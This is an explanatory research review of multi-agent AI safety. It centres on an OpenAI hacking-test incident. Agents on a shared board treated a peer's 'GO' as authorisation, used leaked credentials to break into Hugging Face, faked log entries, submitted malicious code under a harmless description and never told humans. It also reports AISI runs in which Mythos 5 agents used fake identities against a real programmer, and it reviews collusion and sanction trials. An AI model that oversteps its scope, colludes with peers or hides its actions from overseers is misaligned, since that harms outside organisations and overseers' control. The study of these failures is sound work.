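After the impersonation, agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature proved which agent had sent a message, but not that the agent had the right to authorise an attack.

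GO had the same underlying problem. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". When another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took the message as authorisation, as though it had come from its principal, and continued. Another agent found credentials for a cloud service and treated the absence of a HOLD as permission to explore what the credentials gave access to.

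These rules count as norms because agents thanked each other for following them, apologised for false alarms and reproached agents that broke them. But the rules mainly governed how agents treated one another. Respect for a HOLD protected shared files, but it also made the attack more orderly, because agents waited while one of them prepared to copy private data.

### Recruiters and volunteers

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk its own task. For example, an agent could shut down the program it was supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If that failed, the agent could not restore the original. The coordinator assigned several long-running agents to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run these experiments, which they did.

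Recruiters often chose agents that were "poisoned", the board's word for those that had already seen their flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. One such agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent had nothing to lose and that the result would save "hundreds". The agent noted that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but it decided to keep its promise.

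Other agents needed less persuasion. One agreed to an experiment that might crash it permanently and never reported back. Others then warned the board not to repeat the test. Another agent had a very large budget left and worried that it would lose its own chance, but gave in after other agents urged it to sacrifice itself. By contrast, the agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting because it judged the danger to its task too great.

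This was less selfless than it sounds, because an agent that believes it will fail anyway loses little by helping, and several agents reasoned this way. But a purely self-interested agent would have had no reason to help once it could no longer benefit. Wijk and colleagues also noticed no free-riding, and found that agents rarely traded favours explicitly. In the public goods games described earlier, by contrast, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 mostly kept its points. The agents on the board may have behaved differently because they had been trained to work together, or because they saw the others as peers with the same problem.

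### How the attack grew

The attack started as a side project. On 9 July the board's founder found a restricted data set on Hugging Face that might contain records of similar tasks, and asked whether anyone had a login. The next day an agent found working credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved then, and by the afternoon most of the board's traffic was about the attack.

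Wijk and colleagues looked separately at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% of them joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. They then had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
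| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtain credentials or infrastructure that the group could use | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Get the program they had to attack reset | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The two accounts differ slightly on what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think information about the scorer mattered more, because many agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100 agents, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30.

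In smaller samples of transcripts, agents often acknowledged that they were acting outside their task. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused, including one that reasoned, "Current board shows people gaining HF worker RCE, clearly unethical. We won't." ("HF worker RCE" means the ability to run commands on Hugging Face's machines.) A different agent kept using the stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting anything.

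No agent is known to have told a human about the problem. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of them decided that reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board, with the same group that was causing the problem.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI system had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

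### Why so many joined

The outcome was collective misalignment in the sense that the company that ran the agents did not want it. It is harder to establish whether the agents did something they would not have chosen alone.

**Group influence** is the most obvious explanation. The agent that resumed its attack after reading GO changed course because of a message, and another cited "peers doing it" as a reason. Agents that came to the board during the attack also joined very quickly. But the sudden rise in participation does not show that agents were following the crowd. It began when one agent proved that the attack could work, and a thousand agents that each wanted the same information might have reacted to that news independently. Only 21 of the 100 agents gave helping others as a reason, which counts somewhat against the claim by Cotra and her co-authors that agents joined partly from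 a general inclination to help "peers".

**Reward-seeking** by individual agents fits the most common reason, since 97 of the 100 wanted information about the scorer. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that some of these attempts earned rewards. On 13 May, an agent in training that could not find a file it needed searched Hugging Face and used a login credential left exposed online. OpenAI's description mentions no other agent encouraging it, so a single agent could take the first step of the later attack for its own reasons. Reward-seeking does not easily explain why some agents gave up their own chances for the group, unless they already thought they had no chance.

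**Selection** could account for much of the 90% figure. Agents found the board mostly by probing the server for a way to cheat, and were more likely to take part if they had harder tasks and more time to reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 20,000 agents would attack another company whatever the others did. If 90% of those agents find the board but only 0.5% of the rest do, the board will have 900 willing agents and 95 others. Just over 90% of the agents on the board would then join an attack without any persuasion, compared with 5% of all agents. Nearly all the real agents ran on the same model, so any difference in willingness would come mainly from their tasks, budgets and luck. Selection cannot explain why an agent that had stopped on ethical grounds resumed when another agent told it to.

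**Training to work in teams** might explain why agents accepted orders from strangers. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at tasks and to collaborate with other agents, including as a subagent. It believes this training led the model to habitually set up unauthorised channels. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication changed little, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. An earlier board also existed while the research model was being trained, so the model may have learned directly that such boards are useful. One agent reasoned that "We should obey collective", much as a subagent might defer to its orchestrator. But only a quarter of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour.

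The two models also seem to have differed in how often their agents joined the attack. Of the transcripts that mentioned the main board, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from Sol. Since the research model accounted for 95% of the attackers and Sol for 5%, these counts imply that roughly 60% of the research model's agents on the board joined, compared with roughly 30% of Sol's. The difference could come from training, but Sol's agents may also have had smaller budgets or different tasks.

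**Reduced safeguards** made the attack easier. OpenAI ran the test without the system prompt, filters and automatic review that its customers' agents have. It later found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym "can drop over 100x" with its customer prompt and software. However, OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't say whether the agents had access to a message board where others urged them on. Missing safeguards alone can't explain the attack, because most of the tens of thousands of agents in July never joined the board.

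OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But an alert might not have prevented it. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents using a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The most plausible account is that agents came to the board because they faced impossible tasks and were seeking reward, and that the group there gave them credentials, working methods and sometimes a sense of permission. There is strong evidence that the group made the attack possible, but much weaker evidence that it changed the minds of most agents that joined.

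### An experiment that could separate the explanations

In a better test, researchers would randomly assign agents to different conditions, with a simulated company as the target, and compare how many agents in each condition attack it.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same technical information in an anonymous file, or in messages from agents that are attacking | Group influence |
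| A solvable task or an impossible one, with no other agents present | Reward-seeking in each agent |
| Agents placed on the board at random, or only agents that find it themselves | Selection |
| Versions of the model from before and after training in teamwork | Training to work in teams |
| The test prompt and software, or the ones customers use | Reduced safeguards |

The first comparison matters most because the real board supplied information and encouragement together. It could use a single agent and a prepared board, as the experiments on copied cheating did. Some of the possible causes may also have an effect only in combination. Teamwork training, for instance, might have no effect until an agent receives an order, so researchers would need to vary several conditions at once. They would also need to include boards where most agents refuse to attack.

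Wijk and colleagues could not run this experiment on the research model. OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

### Limits of the investigation

The incident happened during a test that rewarded hacking. Many of the tasks were impossible, and some agents could run for days. The incident therefore does not show how often customers' agents would organise themselves like this.

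OpenAI also limited the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with them. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators when making some editorial decisions.

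The first transcripts that OpenAI provided covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On their third visit, the investigators received a much fuller set, which they estimate covers a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. From it they learned that they had been wrong to think "PHASEONE", part of the coordinator's name, referred to a phase of a project. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked as small tests, and the investigators could have missed subtler fakes.

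The most serious weakness is that AI agents did most of the analysis. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. One analysis agent played this down, and another suggested that it might be less worrying because it had been approved on the message board. The investigators warn that their report may therefore make the agents look more impressive, better coordinated or less deceptive than they were. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the classification of motives, which the investigators did not have time to check carefully.

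### Mythos 5 agents that left help for later ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a smaller case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

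One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI's summary describes no coordinator, division of labour or system of vetoes, so this was more like leaving notes for a successor than like the organisation on OpenAI's board.

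The case makes it less likely that the behaviour depends on something peculiar to OpenAI's training, but it shared features with the OpenAI incident that could explain both. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters, and an error in some prompts led agents to believe no solution existed within the rules. However, agents sometimes took unsanctioned actions even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

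AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not specifically told them to avoid social engineering. After reading the published prompt, Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. This conclusion applies less well to the OpenAI agents, because their instructions limited them to one specified flaw and some of them acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of scope. It also doesn't excuse the Mythos 5 agent that created fake identities to pressure a real programmer into accepting malicious code. AISI is still investigating how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

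## Trials of rules, sanctions and institutions

The agents on OpenAI's message board wrote their own rules, which mostly protected their own work. The owner of a marketplace or a shared computer system needs rules that also protect other people. In several trials from 2025 and 2026, researchers tested such rules by running similar groups of agents with and without them.

### Six levers

Most of these trials rely on a few basic levers, each of which addresses a particular failure and can also backfire.

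| Lever | Failure it addresses | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | An agent cheats and returns under a new name | Offenders know who reported them and can take revenge |
| Reputation | An agent cheats partners it will not meet again | A false accusation follows an agent everywhere |
| Sanctions | Breaking a rule pays | Agents punish too much, or punish the wrong agent |
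| Agreed protocols and contracts | Agents can't rely on one another's promises | Cartels can rely on them too |
| Voting | One party writes rules that suit only itself | An operator with many copies of an agent outvotes everyone else |
| A referee with authority | No agent wants to bear the cost of enforcement | The referee is mistaken or dishonest |

Reputation and sanctions both depend on being able to recognise an agent over time. An operator can copy or replace an agent, so a bad record has little effect if the agent can return under another name. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) therefore proposes holding the person or organisation that runs an agent accountable for it.

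### Fines in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* tested sanctions in Cournot competition, in which sellers choose how much to produce and the total amount on sale sets the price. Two firms sold two goods over many rounds. In the experiment's sample prompt, a firm can make one good for $40 a unit and the other for $50. Suppose its rival has the opposite costs, and the price of each good falls in a straight line from $100 as supply grows. If the firms compete, each makes 64% of the sales of the good it produces more cheaply, and both prices settle at about $63. Under market division, each firm drops the good that costs it more to make and acts as a monopolist in the other, so prices rise to $70 and each firm earns 25% more.

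The trial ran GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings under three conditions, with 90 runs per condition. The first condition had no rule. In the second, the prompt forbade collusion, market division and artificially limiting output. In the third, a separate program monitored the market and followed a "governance graph", a public document that lists the states a firm can be in (such as active, warned, fined or suspended) and what moves it between them. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and a firm could return to good standing by changing its behaviour.

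| | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Enforcement lowered the average score (lower is better) in all six pairings. The rule in the prompt made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored worse with it (3.60) than without it (2.93).

A fine deters a firm that cares only about profit if

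*pS* ≥ Δπ,

where *p* is the probability of a fine, *S* is its size and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, the extra profit is just under 20% of what a colluding firm earns. A 35% fine is therefore enough if it falls on about 56% of the rounds in which the firms collude, and a 100% fine is enough if it falls on about 20% of them.

However, the trial does not show that the fines themselves changed the firms' behaviour. In every round under the enforced rule, each firm also read a notice with its current status and advice to "diversify across commodities". Firms with only the rule in their prompt got no such feedback. A condition with notices but no fines would show how much the fines added.

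The trial also doesn't show whether the improvement would last if enforcement stopped. The program monitored the firms throughout and issued 427 fines, almost five per run. *PAVE* (2026) reviewed earlier studies of enforcement among agents and found that none had withdrawn enforcement partway through to see what happened to compliance.

### Punishment by other agents

Without a program to issue fines, agents have to punish one another, which usually lowers the punisher's own payoff. Each agent would rather leave the punishing to others, so enforcement is itself a public good that agents can free-ride on. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents chose each round between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could give up some of their payoff to reward or punish one another. Reasoning models often chose the group without sanctions and free-rode, while GPT-4o agents tended to join the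 group with sanctions and cooperate.

Other trials of costly punishment also had mixed results. The option to punish helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups in the donation game, but *In Search of Machine Normativity* notes that Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished too much and lost resources. It also describes an experiment in which Horiguchi and colleagues prompted agents to be bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost all the agents cheated, and those that punished cheating were themselves punished.

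### Crime in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared punishing an offence with making it impossible. They rebuilt a simulated town from an earlier experiment, in which all ten Grok agents had died within four days. In their version, ten Grok 4.20 agents could work, talk, vote, punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. One agent, Anchor, had instructions in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict".

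For each condition, the table gives totals for five runs of three simulated days each. With ordinary proof, a reported crime led to a sanction about as often as reports to the police in New South Wales lead to legal action. With a signed record of every action, any genuine report led to a sanction.

| Condition | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
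| Sanctions with ordinary proof | 267 | 18 |
| Sanctions with a signed record | 260 | 9 |
| Software blocks every crime | 0 | 0 |

The agents other than Anchor committed fewer crimes when sanctions were possible. Total crimes still rose because Anchor committed more, treating being reported as more of the conflict it was supposed to create. This pattern is uncertain because there were only five runs per condition and the results varied widely between runs.

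Agents reported few crimes, partly because they had to walk to a police station. Hyland-Wood and colleagues therefore ran another study in which agents could report from anywhere, and about a third of crimes led to a report. The signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for ordinary proof, and there were 118 crimes, compared with 154. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

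The incentives help explain why. In a rough calculation for intimidation, an offender gained 80 points of influence from each crime and lost 210 if a report was proven. Offenders therefore came out ahead on average unless at least 38% of crimes led to a sanction, but agents reported only about 33%. A penalty above roughly 240 points would have produced an average loss in this calculation, though it would probably not have stopped an agent whose instructions called for conflict.

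Reporting crimes also put agents at risk. In the first of these two studies, offenders committed 61 crimes against agents that had reported them, and in the second, 32. Blocking crimes in advance avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on reports. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a similar result from a simulated marketplace of 18 agents, where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

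### When the referee cheats

In these town experiments, one honest program checked every action. Hyland-Wood and colleagues later divided the agents among three organisations and put one of them in charge of blocking crimes and judging reports. When that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. The researchers then scripted it to let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and file false reports. Over five runs, its agents committed 71 crimes, and none of the 42 complaints against them succeeded. All 55 false reports led to sanctions against innocent agents.

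In the alternative design, every organisation kept its own copy of the signed record, and an action took effect only if all the organisations other than the agent's own approved it. The same attempts at cheating then produced no crimes and no false convictions. This followed from the design, because the dishonest organisation never ruled on its own agents. But requiring everyone's approval would let a dishonest organisation block other organisations' legitimate actions, or refuse to confirm a real crime by one agent against another. The study did not test this weakness. All three researchers helped design the technology they were testing.

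The experiment's design did not determine how the agents would react to the dishonest referee. Agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, even though none had succeeded. They tried to retaliate no more often than under an honest referee, and no agent proposed removing the offending organisation's agents, though the rules allowed it. At least with this model, system designers can't count on the agents to replace a corrupt referee.

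### Contracts, mediators and reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to encourage cooperation in the same four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, played with instructions to maximise their own points.

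In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If the players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its partner 2 points, the defector is left with 1 and the cooperator gets 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator can achieve much the same without payments. It plays for any agent that delegates its choice, and it cooperates if both delegate but defects if only one does. If one agent delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself.

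Agents could also play the same partner repeatedly, or meet a new partner each round and see a record of its past behaviour. On the scale below, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 the result if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the calculated result if models that earned more points became more common.

| Mechanism | Average result | Result after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
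| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, full reputation records, repeated play, mediators and contracts can all sustain complete cooperation, so the differences in cooperation come from how the models used them. Reputation did worst, and more detailed records made it worse still. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in September 2026, suggests that the agents had no shared norm for interpreting the records. It also says that better versions of the mechanisms might change the ranking.

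Selection favoured cooperation in these games, but in Chassang's economy it worked against agents that served people. The results are compatible because the cooperating agents benefited one another, while Chassang's agents gave part of their output to people who gave nothing back.

Payoffs can also be unequal when the average is high. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

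The same tools could make groups more harmful to outsiders. In the experiment, software enforced every contract perfectly. It would just as reliably enforce a contract that helps sustain a cartel by making any seller that cuts its price compensate the others. Tewolde therefore argues that tests should also examine who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it.

His post also reports an experiment on copies and near-copies, in which agents were given a score for how similar their partner's decisions were to their own. They cooperated more when the score was higher, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary. Agents also tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models. An attacker might therefore win an agent's cooperation with an invented score.

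### Rules in prompts and rules agents vote on

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) found that rules in prompts sometimes work, although the Cournot trial might suggest otherwise. Groups of six agents, all running OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, played a public goods game. Some groups had no rules, some proposed and voted on their own, and some were given rules found beforehand by an automated search. The imposed rules were plain commands, such as "Contribute 10 tokens each round" and "Punish non-contributors with 1 token", and the agents had to do the punishing themselves.

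The score below combines productivity, survival and harm, and could reach at most about 0.6. There were ten runs for each combination.

| What happens to tokens in the shared pool | No rules | Rules agents voted on | Imposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| They grow by half | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| They shrink by a quarter | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The imposed rules did best in the conditions the search had designed them for. When contributing became wasteful, agents with those rules kept contributing and did worst. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the new conditions and adapt.

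Niranjani and colleagues report that no voting group proposed punishment in 30 runs, and conclude that agents are reluctant to sanction their own members. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because only ten of those runs used the game in which agents could pay to punish, and one of the paper's examples of a voted rule is a 5% penalty for low contributions. The agents seem to have been willing to announce penalties, but not to say who would impose them. A leader could impose them, and *PAVE* cites a study in which groups with elected leaders had higher welfare and survived longer than leaderless ones.

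Prompts may have worked here and not in the Cournot market because "contribute 10 tokens" leaves nothing to interpret, whereas a profit-seeking firm can easily interpret its own conduct as fair competition. This is only a guess, since the models and games also differed. A more basic limit is that an operator can write rules only into its own agents' prompts. In a market with many principals, a firm that leaves the rule out may gain an advantage over firms that keep it.

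Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a test of a six-agent system in which 67% of the agents remained vulnerable to overstepping their assigned roles despite rules in the prompt. Checks outside the agents, applied to the messages between them, cut the success rate of planted instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%. These checks included signatures showing where a message came from.

### Törnberg's seven principles

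*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, published in November 2026, discusses how such rules should fit together. Its argument is based on research into human institutions, and it reports no trial of its own. Törnberg proposes seven principles and applies them to science carried out by AI agents.

| Principle | Proposal for AI-run science | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators must review papers before their agents can publish | Careless reviews, or reviewers who trade favours |
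| Accountable authority | Editors earn their role by performance, and authors can appeal | Conformity, and power concentrated in a few editors |
| Separate functions | Judge whether a paper is sound separately from whether it is important | Weaker coordination between the two decisions |
| Independent perspectives | Use reviewers from different operators and model families, and record their views before they see one another's | Unclear when diversity helps more than sharing information |
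| Criticism and correction | Reward replications and well-founded challenges | Too many challenges, some made for strategic reasons |
| Human direction | People set the goals, and agents choose the methods | Agents chase measurable progress and miss unexpected discoveries |
| Adaptation | Compare sets of rules experimentally and revise them | Rules that work separately may fail in combination |

The most important claim is that a group can share information quickly and divide its work well, yet still agree on a wrong answer. Törnberg cites formal models in which more communication leads a community to agree too early. Copies of one model could be especially prone to this, since their agreement adds little evidence. Anthropic's hiring experiment supports the claim, because most groups discussed the candidates and still chose the worse one.

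Measures for governing agents sometimes work against each other. Sharing more information helps agents coordinate but makes their judgements less independent. Stronger rewards produce more contributions, but some agents will do only the minimum needed to earn the reward. A powerful editor can settle disputes quickly but can also silence criticism. Public records make agents accountable, but agents could also use them to coordinate without authorisation.

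Törnberg also argues that formal rules can lead to organisation that nobody intended, as agents develop informal customs and hierarchies around them. His main example is OpenAI's message board. Since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, this is stronger evidence that agents can organise despite a rule than that rules lead them to organise. But the agents also spent days working together to fool a check that they wrongly believed the scorer would make, so a supposed rule gave the group much of its purpose.

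Törnberg proposes testing these ideas by giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules, and measuring separately how much they achieve and whether they keep to the goals people set. He also designed and runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI researchers that applies five of the seven principles. His paper describes how the journal works but reports no results from it.

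### Following the rule but not its purpose

One objection to all these interventions is that agents will learn to satisfy the rule but not its purpose. The Cournot trial is vulnerable to this because its collusion score measures only how concentrated each market is and how far each firm specialises, and the program fined firms for much the same things. Suppose the two firms in the earlier example keep the 64% to 36% split that competition would produce, but each cuts its output of both goods by 18%. The price rises to the monopoly level of $70, and each firm earns about 9.5% more than under competition. Both measures stay at their competitive levels, so the collusion score is zero. The program also checked for firms changing their output together, but it might miss a gradual cut.

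There is no evidence that the firms in the trial did this. Their profits fell under enforcement, but fines account for some of the drop, so we can't tell from it whether buyers paid less.

In one run of the simulated town, agents got around a software limit on the number of each crime. When they had used up their allowance of intimidation, they moved on to punching. The rules imposed in the public goods game failed in a different way, because agents kept obeying them after the rules had stopped serving their purpose.

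*Institutional AI* replies that designers should search their rules for loopholes and publish each correction, as developers do with security software. Its rules are a public, versioned document, so researchers can trace a change in behaviour to a specific change in the rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues would instead block harmful actions, which leaves fewer loopholes to exploit. That works for actions a program can recognise, such as a call to the "punch" tool, but their software can't judge whether a permitted message is misleading.

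Both replies are partly persuasive, but people can correct a rule only if they notice that it has failed, which requires measuring an outcome the rule does not mention. In the Cournot market, the natural outcome to measure would be the price that buyers pay.

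## What research programmes propose to study

The first priority of a joint funding call of up to $10 million, which opened on 11 June 2026, is to find out whether a rule works among thousands of agents that belong to different companies, use real tools and remember past dealings. This is much harder than measuring what buyers pay in a simulated market with two firms and two goods. The funders are Google DeepMind, the philanthropic research funder Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

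### The four areas of the $10 million call

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that new group behaviours can emerge suddenly and that researchers lack the tools to predict or measure them. Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, covers four areas.

| Area | Question | What a successful project would produce |
|---|---|---|
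| Sandboxes and testbeds | Can researchers safely reproduce what large groups of agents do in real use? | A simulated marketplace or workplace, and an account of when its results apply elsewhere |
| Science of agent networks | Which properties of single agents predict what a group does? | A model or measure that forecasts the behaviour of new groups |
| Agent infrastructure | Can agents tell whom they are dealing with and rely on promises? | Attacks on existing protocols, and repairs that withstand them |
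| Oversight and control | Can people notice harmful group behaviour and stop it? | Tools that detect collusion from partial records or trace a failure to its source |

The funders expect the other three areas to depend on good testbeds. Large testbeds are hard to make realistic because every frontier agent costs money to run. Flint recorded a model's response to every possible history in the naming game, but that shortcut would not work for an agent that browses the web and writes code, because nobody could list all its histories. The call suggests training small models to imitate large ones. A good way to check a simulated market would be to see whether it reproduces something economists have already measured, such as the higher margins at neighbouring German petrol stations when both had pricing software.

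The second area includes tests for dangerous abilities or goals that a group has but its individual members lack, such as joint resistance to shutdown. Testing for group goals requires a workable definition of one. According to Schmidt Sciences, existing definitions either require far too many observations or rely on abstractions that are hard to apply. The definition matters in cases like OpenAI's message board, where it is unclear whether the group had a goal of its own or whether hundreds of agents each wanted the same information.

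In the third area, the funders want researchers to strengthen existing standards, such as the Agent2Agent protocol for messages between agents, because replacements would struggle to win users. Identifying agents is a particular problem because an operator can copy, modify or merge them. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), which announced a weekend contest based on the same four areas, cites a count of 7,905 names for the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board, an average of more than six each, so a reputation attached to a name would have been of little use.

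Oversight has to detect harmful tasks that have been split into harmless-looking parts. In a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers had Claude split the work into innocent-looking pieces and gave those to Claude subagents. Anderson points out that Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch this. He cites work by Makins and colleagues in which checking each agent's record separately failed against the same tactic. If the pieces ran on several companies' models, no company would have all the records.

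The call excludes toy systems, such as repeated games with a few fixed moves, unless applicants can show how the results would extend to agents with tools and lasting memory. Many of the experiments described in earlier sections would not qualify as they stand. The exclusion is reasonable because those games differ from real markets, but results from more realistic systems can be harder to explain. Ashery's team could trace a group's bias to how agents reacted to two failed matches because the game was simple. In a realistic marketplace, researchers might see prices rise and be unable to say why.

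According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's guidelines for applicants, projects last one or two years and can receive up to $300,000, or up to $1 million in a higher tier. The whole budget would pay for 33 projects at the lower limit or ten at the higher one. For comparison, the outside investigation of the OpenAI incident used about $400,000 worth of model access.

Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to name the winners in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's blog listed no awards as of 26 October, and there seems to have been no public announcement by early December.

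If groups of agents behaved differently in testbeds than in real use, no matter how realistic the tools were, the emphasis on testbeds would be hard to justify, and the money would be better spent on access to records from deployed agents. Large testbeds would also matter less if tests on two or three agents reliably predicted what thousands do. That seems unlikely, since one group preference in Flint's experiments reversed only in groups of six or more.

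### General intelligence from a network of agents

The call names three papers as its inspiration, each from one of the funders. One is the report by Hammond and colleagues that contains the taxonomy of group failures. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could first appear as a "patchwork", or network of agents. AGI means an AI system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Each agent in the patchwork would be too limited to count as AGI, but together they would cover the full range of tasks. Most safety methods assume instead that AGI will be a single system, which its developer can test before release.

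The argument starts from the uneven abilities of individual agents. One may search well, another may read documents well, and a third may run code. An orchestrator that gives each of them the right part of a financial report can produce something none of them could produce alone. Companies have a reason to build such networks because a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks if a cheaper specialist is good enough. Shared protocols then let agents find one another and use one another's skills. A patchwork AGI could emerge this way without anyone planning it, and perhaps without anyone noticing. The network could even hire people for narrow jobs and still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, if it set the goals itself.

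The premise about individual agents has weakened since December 2025. The paper notes that most models could not yet handle three-hour software tasks. In November 2026, METR reported that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 27 hours. A network adds less as single agents become more capable. The cost argument has held up better, since a specialist can stay cheaper than the best model however good that model becomes.

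The financial report also doesn't prove that a group has a new ability, because one agent with all the tools might write it too. A fair comparison would give a single agent the same tools and computing budget as the whole network. In a related comparison, Anthropic had agents look for vulnerabilities in code, either by coordinating or by searching separate parts of it. Anderson reports that the two approaches found similar numbers of vulnerabilities for the same amount of text processed. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where speed matters and one agent can use another's discovery to decide what to look for.

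Because a patchwork AGI would have no launch date, Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across many fields, and for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes adding such detection to the monitoring of agent economies. If single agents kept matching networks of agents with the same budget across many fields, this detection would become a low priority. Safeguards against collusion would still be useful, because agents can collude without general intelligence.

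### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: rules for the markets in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and outside regulation. They do not report testing any of the four.

The market would be a sandbox, separate from the open internet and the real financial system but connected to them by a few monitored channels. Some actions would need a person's approval. The paper acknowledges that agents are valuable only if they can affect the real world, that every channel is a possible escape route, and that people could not keep up with the approval requests. Muse and Dots already shop in the human economy, so the proposal comes late for them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) treats agents that take part in that economy as being in a fully permeable sandbox.

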